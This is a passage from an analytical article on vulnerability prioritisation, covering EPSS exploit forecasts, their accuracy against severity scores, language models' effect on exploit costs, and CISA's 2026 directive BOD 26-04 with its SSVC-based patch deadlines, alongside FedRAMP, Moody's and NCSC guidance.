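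The developers train on 12 months of history. To test a model, they train it on data ending two months ago and compare its forecasts with the attacks that followed. They treat a listing in the KEV catalog as information about the vulnerability, not as an attack, because it shows only that someone had exploited the vulnerability at some earlier time. FIRST notes that a listing could even lower later risk if defenders rush to patch.

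EPSS has changed a good deal since its first version, a formula simple enough for a spreadsheet:

| Version | Scores published from | Main features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 variables |
| 2 | March 2022 | Machine learning, over 1,000 variables |
| 3 | March 2023 | About 1,500 variables |
| 4 | March 2025 | Adds malware activity and detections on individual computers |
| 5 | 15 June 2026 | Better recognition of dangerous exploit code, recalibrated probabilities |

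The current version of EPSS, version 5, scores more than 318,000 CVEs, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. FIRST publishes new scores daily, and Empirical Security sells hourly updates.

### Coverage and efficiency

Two measures show how well a rule for choosing vulnerabilities works. Coverage is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the rule selects. Efficiency is the share of selected vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. A rule that selects every vulnerability has perfect coverage but very low efficiency, so neither measure is enough to judge a rule by itself.

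Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 10,000 open vulnerabilities and attackers will exploit 200 of them next month:

| Rule | Selected | Exploited among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity 7.0 or higher | 5,000 | 150 | 75% | 3% |
| EPSS 10% or higher | 300 | 120 | 60% | 40% |
| EPSS 2% or higher | 1,000 | 160 | 80% | 16% |

The severity rule covers more exploited vulnerabilities than the stricter EPSS rule, but only if the company can fix everything on its list. FIRST cites research that most organisations fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities a month. If this company can fix 1,200, it will get through less than a quarter of the severity list. Choosing from that list at random, it would fix about 36 of the 200 exploited vulnerabilities, or 18%. It could fix everything on the longer EPSS list, including 160 of the exploited vulnerabilities,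 and still have capacity left over.

FIRST's own figures look similar. On 1 October 2023 the NVD had given severity scores to 139,473 CVEs, and sensors recorded exploitation attempts against 3,852 of those over the next 30 days. A severity threshold of 7.0 selected 57.4% of the CVEs, with 82.2% coverage and 4.0% efficiency. An EPSS threshold of 10% selected 2.7%, with 63.2% coverage and 65.2% efficiency. FIRST doesn't recommend any particular threshold, because organisations differ in how much risk they accept and how much work they can do.

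### Severity as a predictor

Researchers doubted that severity predicts exploitation long before language models could write exploits. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci used the method that linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s. They compared vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited with similar ones that they had not, to see whether the exploited ones had higher severity scores.

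One study concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high severity score was no better than picking flaws at random. Published exploit code was a better warning sign, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was the best. In both cases someone has already developed an exploit, so we would expect these signs to predict attacks if the effort of developing exploits was holding attackers back.

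Severity does slightly better in FIRST's 2023 figures. Sensors recorded attempts against 2.8% of all the scored CVEs, so choosing at random would have had an efficiency of 2.8%. The severity rule's efficiency was 4.0%, about 1.4 times the random rate, and the EPSS rule's was 65.2%, about 24 times the random rate. The forecasts also did better in the 2023 paper on version 3 of EPSS. According to *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025), that paper found that a severity threshold of 7.0 and an EPSS threshold of 8.8% each covered 82% of exploited vulnerabilities, with efficiencies of 3.9% and 45.5% respectively.

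The EPSS developers produced these comparisons and measured exploitation with the kind of sensor data that EPSS learns from, which gives it an advantage. They have not presented EPSS as a full measure of risk. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) suggested that defenders consider severity and probability of exploitation together but keep them separate, fix the flaws that rate high on both, and postpone those that rate low on both.

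### Combining the catalog, EPSS and severity

Shimizu and Hashimoto tested a rule of this kind on 28,377 CVEs published between April 2022 and April 2023. Their rule selects a vulnerability if it is in the KEV catalog or has an EPSS score of at least 8.8%, and if its severity is also at least 7.0. They measured exploitation from security companies' public reports, which described attacks on 90 of the vulnerabilities. Apart from the 16,182, the counts below follow from their percentages:

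| Rule | Selected | Exploited among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severity 7.0 or higher | 16,182 | 81 | 90.0% | 0.5% |
| In the KEV catalog | about 105 | 78 | 86.7% | 74.3% |
| EPSS 8.8% or higher | about 900 | 44 | 48.9% | 4.9% |
| Combined rule | about 850 | 77 | 85.6% | 9.1% |

Shimizu and Hashimoto emphasise that the combined rule cut urgent work by about 95% compared with the severity rule and lost little coverage. But the KEV catalog alone found one more exploited vulnerability than the combined rule, with an eighth of the work. They also report that combining the catalog with EPSS found 48 vulnerabilities that neither found "individually", but 41 of these were in the catalog and the other 7 had high EPSS scores. For a defender who already follows the catalog, EPSS added seven exploited vulnerabilities and hundreds of others to fix. The severity filter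 then removed eight exploited vulnerabilities, at least two of them probably by mistake.

None of the rules in the table was a real forecast, because Shimizu and Hashimoto used the catalog and the EPSS scores from 30 April 2023, the last day of the period, when many of the attacks had already happened. A catalog of known attacks will naturally contain most of the flaws that security companies have reported as attacked.

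The study is more useful for what it shows about EPSS. The same 8.8% threshold covered 82.0% of exploited vulnerabilities in the 2023 paper but 48.9% in this study, while the catalog's coverage rose from 5.9% to 86.7%. This is probably because the two studies define exploitation differently. Sensors mostly detect large-scale automated attempts, while security companies report break-ins they consider important. The security blog SCADA StrangeLove (2025) also argues that EPSS is good at ranking exploitation that is visible at scale and much worse at ranking targeted attacks.

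### Forecasts that inherit old costs

Suppose attackers have rarely used a certain kind of flaw because each exploit took a specialist a month. A model trained on past attacks, such as EPSS, will learn that such flaws are unlikely targets. If a language model can later do the work in a day, EPSS has no separate term for effort that its developers could lower, because the old effort is part of the pattern the model learned.

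In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) compared scoring systems on a reconstruction of the Ukrainian power network that attackers broke into in 2015. They found that EPSS scores were very low for the kinds of devices used in substations, and attribute this to the difficulty of making money from attacking them. These scores may be accurate for criminals but still mislead power grid operators, whose likely attackers include states.

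A fall in exploit costs would probably appear first among vulnerabilities that EPSS rates as improbable. An invented example shows how hard it would be to notice:

| In one month | Before the fall in cost | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited among 10,000 vulnerabilities above the threshold | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exploited among 290,000 below the threshold | 2,900 (1%) | 8,700 (3%) |
| Efficiency of the EPSS rule | 50% | 50% |
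| Coverage of the EPSS rule | 63% | 36% |

Efficiency is still 50%, so a defender who checks whether the selected vulnerabilities were worth the effort will see no change. Coverage has fallen by almost half, but measuring it requires knowing about attacks on the vulnerabilities the rule did not select.

The example also shows why a single miss proves little. SCADA StrangeLove cites MongoBleed, a flaw in the MongoDB database that CISA added to its catalog while the flaw's EPSS score was close to zero. In the example, attackers exploit 2,900 vulnerabilities a month that were unlikely to be exploited, even before the cost falls, and each would look like a forecasting mistake afterwards. The forecast is wrong only if attackers exploit more of these vulnerabilities than the probabilities imply.

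Sensors may miss the attacks that would reveal such an error. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found that half of all known exploited CVEs never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations. If cheaper exploits lead attackers to programs with a few hundred users, those attacks will be even rarer. Empirical Security's own sensors track more than 18,000 exploited CVEs, but its *Empirical Foundation* states that a lack of observed activity means only that the company did not see any.

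Published exploit code is an important input to the forecast, but it may also become less reliable. An attacker who privately builds an exploit with a model leaves no public code for EPSS to detect, and faulty AI-generated exploits make some harmless flaws look dangerous. For version 5, the developers improved the tool that sorts exploit code, which should help with the faulty exploits but not the private ones.

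### Whether frequent updating keeps up

The usual reply is that EPSS can keep up with new exploitation because its scores change every day. Hellsten and colleagues cite research that followed scores for 360 days and found that an average of 677 vulnerabilities changed score each day, with rises more than three times as common as falls. If attackers start using a vulnerability with a low score and a sensor detects the attacks, the score can rise quickly.

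But the daily update changes only the information about each vulnerability. The way EPSS relates that information to attacks changes when the developers release a newly trained model, and they released none in the 15 months between versions 4 and 5. The daily files used in *Ties at the Top*, from March 2025 to spring 2026, all carry the same model identifier. If a type of flaw became easy to exploit during that time, its EPSS scores would not have reflected the change until someone published an exploit or some other input changed.

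That lag did little harm in the past. Empirical Security says version 3 lost accuracy only slightly over two years. But attackers' costs may not have changed much in those years, so the slow decline is weak evidence about 2026.

On 4 May 2026, the EPSS developers tested versions 4 and 5 on the same data, using a measure on which random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect model scores 1. Version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. Newer training data and better methods may each account for some of the gain, but the developers did not separate their effects. According to Empirical Security (2026), they trained version 5 partly "with the Mythos crisis in mind". They announced it in May, before criminals could download a model comparable to Mythos Preview, so its training data cannot include attacks made with one.

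In *EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late*, the security company Nucleus examined 22 of the 122 CVEs that CISA added to its catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. It found that their EPSS scores moved 121 times more after the listing than before it. The sample is small, and some of the later rise is automatic because the listing is an input to EPSS. Still, a score that moves mainly after CISA has announced the attacks gives defenders little new information.

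*Ties at the Top* is the most careful independent test and includes a counterexample. CVE-2025-68613 had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 after 30 days, more than seven weeks before CISA listed it. The paper ranked each CVE by the scores it had 30 days after publication, selected the top 5% and counted how many CISA added to its catalog over the next 180 days:

| CVEs published | Later added to the catalog | Selected by EPSS | Selected by severity |
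| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17 March to 31 December 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 |

EPSS was clearly better than severity scores for 2025. CVEs tied at a severity of 9.8 took 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the severity list, and the researchers chose among them by publication date. Even the best possible tie-breaking would have found only nine of the 40. For early 2026, severity could have found anywhere from one to five of the 11, depending on how ties were broken, so it is unclear which did better.

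The 2026 group matters more because its last 180-day period ran until 27 October and so included the months when strong models became available. EPSS coverage fell from 40% to 27%, as the argument about old costs predicts, but the 27% is three of only 11 cases. If its true coverage were still 40%, EPSS would find three or fewer of 11 about 30% of the time by chance. The scores all came from version 4, so the result doesn't show whether version 5 corrected any loss.

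Both methods missed more than half of the vulnerabilities that CISA later listed, 21 of 40 in the 2025 group and 6 of 11 in the 2026 group. The test excluded vulnerabilities that CISA had already listed by day 30, 92 in the 2025 group and 33 in the 2026 group. That is two to three times as many as CISA listed later.

A better test of the argument would take all the vulnerabilities with EPSS scores below 1%, add up their probabilities each month to get the expected number of exploited vulnerabilities, and compare that with the actual number. If the actual number rose steadily above the expected number, EPSS would be underestimating attackers' interest in flaws it rates as unlikely to be exploited. Only a company with large sensor networks could run this test, and even it would undercount attacks on rare software.

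Like Garrity, Empirical Security found that the number of exploited vulnerabilities had not kept pace with the number disclosed in 2026. The company also says the exploited ones were easier to spot than one would expect from the total, though it has an interest in that result.

### Language models as forecasters and triage tools

A language model could in principle avoid the problem of old data by reading about a new flaw and working out whether attackers would want it. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested this with 50,000 CVEs. GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 each received the public data on a CVE and estimated the probability of exploitation within 30 days. For a defender able to fix 10% of all CVEs, the results were:

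| Source of the ranking | Approximate coverage |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 35% |
| EPSS | 80% |
| Empirical Security's paid model | 95% |

The models both overestimated and underestimated the risk. They reused a small set of probabilities, so many CVEs tied, as many do under severity scores. The models' efficiency dropped sharply beyond about 15% coverage, probably because they had already run out of flaws with publicly known attacks.

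The company makes EPSS and sells a rival model, so it had a reason to want the language models to do badly. The language models it tested are also old, and today's are far stronger. But a stronger model given the same public entry would still lack the sensor data that EPSS learns from. A fairer test of what language models can add would give them recent attack reports or let them try to build the exploit.

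Cost is a weaker objection than Empirical Security suggests. The test cost $2,400, and the company calculates that rescoring 250,000 CVEs every hour with all three models would cost $288,000 a day, but few defenders need that much rescoring. At the same prices, one model could score each of the 17,223 CVEs published in November 2026 once for about $280, although EPSS is free.

Researchers have also tested language models on a narrower task, applying Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). This method from Carnegie Mellon University replaces the numerical score with a short series of questions, such as whether anyone has exploited the flaw and whether an attacker would gain partial or total control. A decision tree then maps the answers to an action. *Prompting the Priorities* (2025) compared four models' answers for 384 vulnerabilities with existing expert annotations, using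 12 ways of writing the prompt and more than 165,000 queries.

Gemini did best on the question about exploitation, with an F1 score of 0.79 (F1 combines coverage and efficiency, and a perfect score is 1). It was also the only model to get most of the final decisions right. Its answers are too unreliable for an organisation to act on without checking, but a model could draft answers for an analyst to review.

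EPSS estimates whether a vulnerability will be exploited. The exploitation question in SSVC is easier because it covers attacks that have already happened, which a model with access to current reports could look up. SSVC also includes questions about how exposed a system is and how much the organisation depends on it. No model can answer those from a CVE entry, because the answers depend on the organisation's own network.

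## The 2026 US directive on which vulnerabilities to patch first

On 10 June 2026 the US government adopted a decision tree based on SSVC as its patching policy. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 gives federal agencies a deadline for every vulnerability on every system, ranging from three days to the system's next major upgrade. In its announcement, CISA (2026) said agencies must fix high-risk vulnerabilities quickly "while deferring action for lower-risk vulnerabilities".

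### Whom it binds and what it replaced

The directive binds civilian executive branch agencies and covers systems that other organisations run for them. It exempts national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Contractors have to comply only if their contracts require it, but agencies must review those contracts and decide what to change. CISA cannot impose the deadlines on anyone else, though it encourages all organisations to use the same method.

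Two older directives lapsed on the same day. CISA's BOD 19-02, from April 2019, set deadlines by severity score. Agencies had 15 days to fix a critical vulnerability and 30 days to fix a high one, counted from the day CISA's scans first detected it, but only on systems reachable over the internet. BOD 22-01, the 2021 directive that set up the KEV catalog, also covered internal systems, but only for vulnerabilities in the catalog. By default, CISA gave agencies two weeks to fix each one, or six months if its CVE number dated from before 2021.

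Neither directive set a deadline for patching a vulnerability on an internal system, however severe, if nobody was known to have exploited that vulnerability. Deferring such vulnerabilities therefore loosens the rules less than it seems to, because agencies were already allowed to leave them unpatched.

CISA cites AI as one reason for the change, warning in its announcement that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. The Record's *CISA to require federal agencies to patch some cyber vulnerabilities* quotes Chris Butera, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, as saying that defenders can't take weeks to patch systems that attackers can exploit automatically and in bulk. Both statements are about how fast attackers move, and neither addresses the 2025 argument about long-neglected vulnerabilities.

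### Four questions and their deadlines

An agency's deadline depends on four questions:

- Public exposure: can strangers reach the system over a public network such as the internet?
- Known exploitation: is the vulnerability in the KEV catalog?
- Automation: can attackers reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets and preparing the exploit to delivering it and exploiting the flaw?
- Control: does a successful attack give partial or total control of the vulnerable software?

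CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE. Agencies have to work out only the exposure of their own systems.

Some press accounts imply that the three-day deadline applies only to vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. The full list of combinations, in CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree*, shows that it also covers one kind of vulnerability with no known attacks. (CERT/CC is the Carnegie Mellon centre that maintains SSVC.)

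| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Control | Not in the KEV catalog | In the KEV catalog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | Partial | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
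| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

According to Butera in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*, agencies must fix a vulnerability within three days if at least three of the four questions have the dangerous answer. They have 14 days to fix any other vulnerability in the catalog. An agency can defer a fix only if the system is not exposed, the vulnerability is not in the catalog and attackers cannot automate the attack, and in that case the amount of control an attacker would gain makes no difference.

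Forensic triage means checking whether an attacker has already broken in. It is needed because a patch does not remove an intruder. According to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, under CISA's guidance agencies identify the affected systems within two hours of a listing, collect evidence and patch within a day, and write a report by the end of the third day.

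The deadlines are in calendar days and can change. An agency gets more time if it takes a system off the internet, and less if CISA adds the vulnerability to the catalog. Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so there is no record yet of how well they do.

### Three vulnerabilities in the table

Take three invented vulnerabilities at one agency:

| Vulnerability | Exposed | In the catalog | Automatable | Control | Deadline |
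| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flaw in a remote-access gateway that attackers are already using | Yes | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days and forensic triage |
| New flaw in a plugin on the public website that leaks some visitors' records | Yes | No | Yes | Partial | 14 days |
| Flaw from 2019 in an internal records server, severity 8.1, never exploited | No | No | No | Total | Next upgrade |

The 2021 directive would have allowed two weeks to patch the gateway. The 2026 directive would still require the patch within three days if attackers had not yet used the flaw. For the plugin flaw, the 2019 directive would have allowed 30 days if its severity was high and set no deadline if it was medium.

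The flaw in the records server is the kind of impractical vulnerability the 2025 argument is about. Its score of 8.1 reflects that an attacker could take total control of the server over the network without an account, but that the attack complexity is high. The agency can leave the flaw until it next rebuilds the server, and CISA sets no deadline for the rebuild. If the server faced the internet, the agency would have 14 days to patch it, compared with 30 under the 2019 directive. If attackers used the flaw somewhere and CISA added it to the catalog, the agency would have 14 days even if the server didn't face the internet, compared with six months under the 2021 directive.

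The new rules are therefore stricter about old vulnerabilities that attackers have started using. Compliance Hub (2026), a website about security rules, describes two that CISA added to its catalog in August. One, a 2019 flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database, had to be patched within three days. The other, a 2015 flaw in a Linux component, is useful only to someone who already has access to the machine, and had to be patched within two weeks. The default deadline for both would have been six months under the 2021 directive.

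### The case for deferral

The best argument for deferral is that little of the work is urgent. CISA tried the rules on one agency's vulnerabilities and found that 1% needed fixing within three days, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. AFCEA presents these figures as if they described federal agencies in general, but The Record reports that they come from a single agency.

Suppose an agency has 10,000 open vulnerabilities, divided in the same way. About 100 are urgent, more than 6,000 can wait, and up to 3,900 are due in 14 or 60 days. Even if all 3,900 had the longer deadline, the agency would have to fix about 1,950 a month. If everything were due in 60 days, it would have to fix 5,000 a month. Organisations typically fix 10% to 15% of their open vulnerabilities a month, which here would be 1,000 to 1,500. Deferral brings the work much closer to what staff can do, but it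 may not leave them time to spare. One patch often fixes several vulnerabilities, which would reduce the work.

Attack data also support deferring some patches. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026), in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common*, found for Microsoft that attacks concentrate on a small group of high-impact vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's data through June 2026 show no rise in the number of vulnerabilities first exploited more than two years after publication. On that evidence, an agency that spent the summer patching its gateways instead of its old records servers used its staff well.

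### When a deferred vulnerability becomes profitable

A vulnerability enters the KEV catalog only after someone has exploited it. If a criminal pays $2,000 for a model to build an exploit for the records server, the answers to the four questions stay the same, and so does the deadline. Both change only after someone notices an attack and reports it to CISA, which will be too late for the first victims. CISA acknowledged this limit in its advice on the 2021 directive, saying that a vulnerability nobody is exploiting now may still be exploited later. It also warned that attackers combine lesser flaws. An attacker who gets into an agency with a stolen password would find the deferred vulnerabilities still unpatched on its internal network.

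The danger is probably smaller for federal agencies than for the other organisations that CISA wants to follow its example. Agencies attract foreign states' spies, and Carlini and colleagues left states out of their 2025 argument because states already have the resources they need. A spy who wanted the records server could have paid a specialist to build the exploit in 2019. Cheaper exploits and a rule that lets organisations delay patching old vulnerabilities make more difference to a small company that was never worth a specialist's time.

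Language models affect the directive's automation question most directly. CERT/CC's definition includes weaponization, in which an attacker turns a known flaw into a working exploit. Anthropic measured this step for the Windows vulnerabilities in its June test. If models can do it reliably for a vulnerability and attackers can automate the rest, the right answer changes from no to yes. The patch for the records server would then be due in 60 days instead of at the next upgrade.

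*How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders*, by the security company Tenable, found that taking a system off the public internet can lengthen the deadlines for 76.7% of its vulnerabilities. By CERT/CC's table, the deadline would lengthen for every vulnerability outside the catalog, which is nearly all of them. Tenable's figure therefore probably counts only the vulnerabilities that become deferrable, which are those that attackers cannot exploit automatically. If so, about three-quarters of all vulnerabilities can be deferred on internal systems only because CISA has judged that attackers cannot automate their exploitation.

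CISA has to review the deadlines every year and keep studying whether advances in technology call for shorter ones. That review covers the table of deadlines, though, and shortening the 60-day deadline would not help the records server. CISA would also have to recheck its answers for hundreds of thousands of old CVEs.

### Assuming that every attack can be automated

FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, responded to the directive within a week. Under a rule called "Assume It's Automatable", FedRAMP (2026) requires cloud providers to treat every exploit as automatable unless they have evidence that it is not.

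If agencies applied the same assumption to CISA's table, every vulnerability would be due within 60 days, and any exposed vulnerability that gave total control would be due in three days, whether or not anyone had exploited it. The automation question would no longer distinguish between vulnerabilities. In the example of 10,000 vulnerabilities, more than 6,000 would gain a 60-day deadline, and the agency would again have to fix 5,000 a month. Cloud providers may manage this better than agencies because they run many similar systems. FedRAMP also lets them reduce the danger in ways other than patching, such as making a system unreachable from the internet.

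FedRAMP had planned to make its new rules mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Because of the directive, it brought the date forward to 7 December 2026. Providers have until 7 March 2027 to comply under a corrective plan, and FedRAMP will revoke the certification of any that don't.

The assumption is too strong for some vulnerabilities. All the Windows flaws in Anthropic's test require the attacker to have an account on the machine, which a better model doesn't provide. The 2015 Linux flaw is similar. If CISA had judged the flaw automatable and able to give total control, the patch would have been due in three days rather than two weeks. The automation question is still useful for flaws like these because the answer depends on the attacker's access as well as on the effort of building an exploit.

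Cheap exploits could also affect whether control counts as total or partial. Under the directive, control is partial if an attacker has only a low chance of gaining total control and cannot reasonably make enough attempts to succeed. If failed attempts have become cheap, as Vauda argues, attackers may now be able to make enough of them. The effect is probably smaller here, since attempts against a live system may alert its defenders.

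### Deadlines and actual speed

Several specialists doubt that agencies can meet the deadlines. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley calls them "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a schedule that every company should follow. It also notes that CISA does not deal with vulnerabilities that have no patch, or with those that attackers use before CISA lists them. The directive does cover part of the second case, because agencies have three days to patch an exposed vulnerability that attackers can automate and that gives total control, even if CISA has not listed it. *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, finds the deadlines shorter than those of most mature companies and points out that weekends and holidays count toward them.

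Butera told reporters that CISA chose three days instead of 24 hours because it believed agencies could meet that deadline, and offered help with forensic triage. AFCEA notes that agencies had lost staff and money in the Trump administration's cuts.

Organisations outside the government currently take far longer:

| Deadline or measurement | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Directive: exposed system, vulnerability in the catalog | 3 or 14 |
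| Directive: longest deadline for an exposed system | 60 |
| Verizon: median time to fix a catalog vulnerability fully, 2025 | 43 |
| Moody's: median for catalog vulnerabilities used in ransomware attacks | 59 |
| Moody's: median for all catalog vulnerabilities | 87 |
| Moody's: median for other vulnerabilities | 107 |

The Verizon figure probably makes organisations look faster at patching than they are, because it presumably covers only the 26% of catalog vulnerabilities that they fully fixed. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the data predate the surge in AI-assisted vulnerability research, so organisations were already slow before it began.

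Moody's, the credit-rating agency, included its medians in a report on 19 October 2026, but it first published them in April, in *Risks posed by unpatched software flaws vary by industry and region* (2026), using data up to February. The data come from its affiliate Bitsight, which scanned about 9,500 companies and public bodies that Moody's rates from the internet, as an attacker would. Each delay runs from when Bitsight first detects a vulnerability to when it no longer can. Bitsight may take days or weeks to start detecting a new vulnerability, so the true delays are longer. It also tracks only about 35% of the catalog.

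Bitsight can see only exposed systems, and the directive never allows deferral on those. Half of the vulnerabilities outside the catalog were still visible after 107 days, so a typical organisation in the sample would miss even the directive's longest deadline for exposed systems, which is 60 days. Meeting that deadline would also require a large change, although the three-day deadline gets most of the attention.

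These organisations do fix known exploited vulnerabilities faster, but only by 20 days. The directive would make the gap much wider. Organisations would have three or 14 days to fix an exposed vulnerability that attackers have used, and up to 60 days to fix one that they have not. Even 14 days is often too slow to beat the first attack. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Rapid7 figures for the third quarter of 2026.

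Moody's found no clear link between an industry's median patching speed and how often its companies suffered breaches. Industries in which more companies had left a catalog vulnerability open for 45 days or longer did have more breaches. More than a quarter of organisations had one over a year old. Moody's explains that attackers need only one way in, so the few vulnerabilities an organisation never fixes matter more than its typical speed. This supports setting deadlines for each system, as CISA does, instead of a target for the average. It is also a reason for caution about deferring vulnerabilities indefinitely, although Moody's measured exposed vulnerabilities that attackers were known to use.

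### Moody's on smaller companies

In its October report, Moody's expects small and mid-sized companies to become more worthwhile targets as AI lowers the cost of an attack, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). This is the 2025 argument, made by a credit analyst. Moody's says high computing costs and restricted access to the best models still limit large automated campaigns, but expects these barriers to be temporary.

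Moody's data are somewhat reassuring for smaller companies. Among the tenth of organisations with the largest number of critical systems on the internet, 78% had a catalog vulnerability that had been open for at least 45 days, compared with 7.2% of the tenth with the fewest. Attackers may gain more than before from trying small companies and still find that few have a suitable way in. But even the smallest organisations in the sample are large enough to have a credit rating, and the catalog mostly covers widely used software, so the data leave out a shop whose booking program has 800 users.

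Moody's can put pressure on companies outside CISA's authority. TechTarget's *AI will drive up credit cost of weak cyberdefenses, says Moody's* (2026) reports that Moody's expects weak security to raise borrowing costs and companies with poor patching to fall further behind. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, thinks this will help security staff get money from their boards. The pressure is weakest on small firms that don't sell bonds.

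### What other authorities advise

The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) takes the opposite default, advising organisations to install every update as soon as possible, preferably automatically, unless there is a reason not to. The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default* reports that the NCSC's 2024 guidance sets timescales of five days for internet-facing software, a week for operating systems and applications, and 14 days for internal services and software. Under that advice, the agency in the example would normally have fixed its records server within two weeks of the patch. The guidance is not binding, however, and organisations that agree with it may not have the staff to follow it.

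If exploit costs are falling, updating by default has the advantage that nobody has to predict which vulnerabilities attackers will want. But updates can break other systems. The NCSC tells organisations to test updates and consider releasing them in stages, and Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns* notes an exception for safety-critical systems.

In May 2026 Britain's NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers more flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*, it advised them to start with devices at the edge of the network and work inwards. Where automatic updates are not possible, it recommends SSVC, the method behind CISA's table. The British and American approaches therefore differ most for software that can update itself, and both put exposed systems first for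 the rest.

The NCSC has also warned against using AI to look for more vulnerabilities without a way to deal with them. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* reports the NCSC's view that, for most organisations, patching known vulnerabilities and controlling access still matter more than zero-days.

### Protection without a patch

An agency can also protect a system by making it harder to reach. Taking it off the public internet helps against both old and undiscovered vulnerabilities, and does not require forecasting what attackers will do. CISA encourages this by allowing more time to patch some flaws on such systems. If the agency in the example moved its gateway behind another layer of protection, it would still have to patch the flaw within three days, because attackers were using it and could automate a takeover. But the deadline for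 an unlisted flaw in the same gateway would go from three days to 60.

Agencies cannot take a public website off the internet, and taking other systems off it gives little protection once an attacker is inside the network. It can also make an intrusion worse, because the agency can now defer most patches on those systems and may leave vulnerabilities open for years. An intruder with one stolen password could then choose among many vulnerabilities, each of which a model might turn into a working exploit for a modest sum. Dividing the network into separate parts limits the damage, because an intruder in one part cannot easily reach the others.

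The NCSC advises replacing systems that no longer receive patches or bringing them back under support, especially if they face the internet. In its advice on the 2021 directive, CISA told agencies to remove a system from the network if they could not fix a listed vulnerability in time, and it counted isolation as removal. Neither that advice nor the new directive requires removing old systems whose vulnerabilities nobody has yet exploited.
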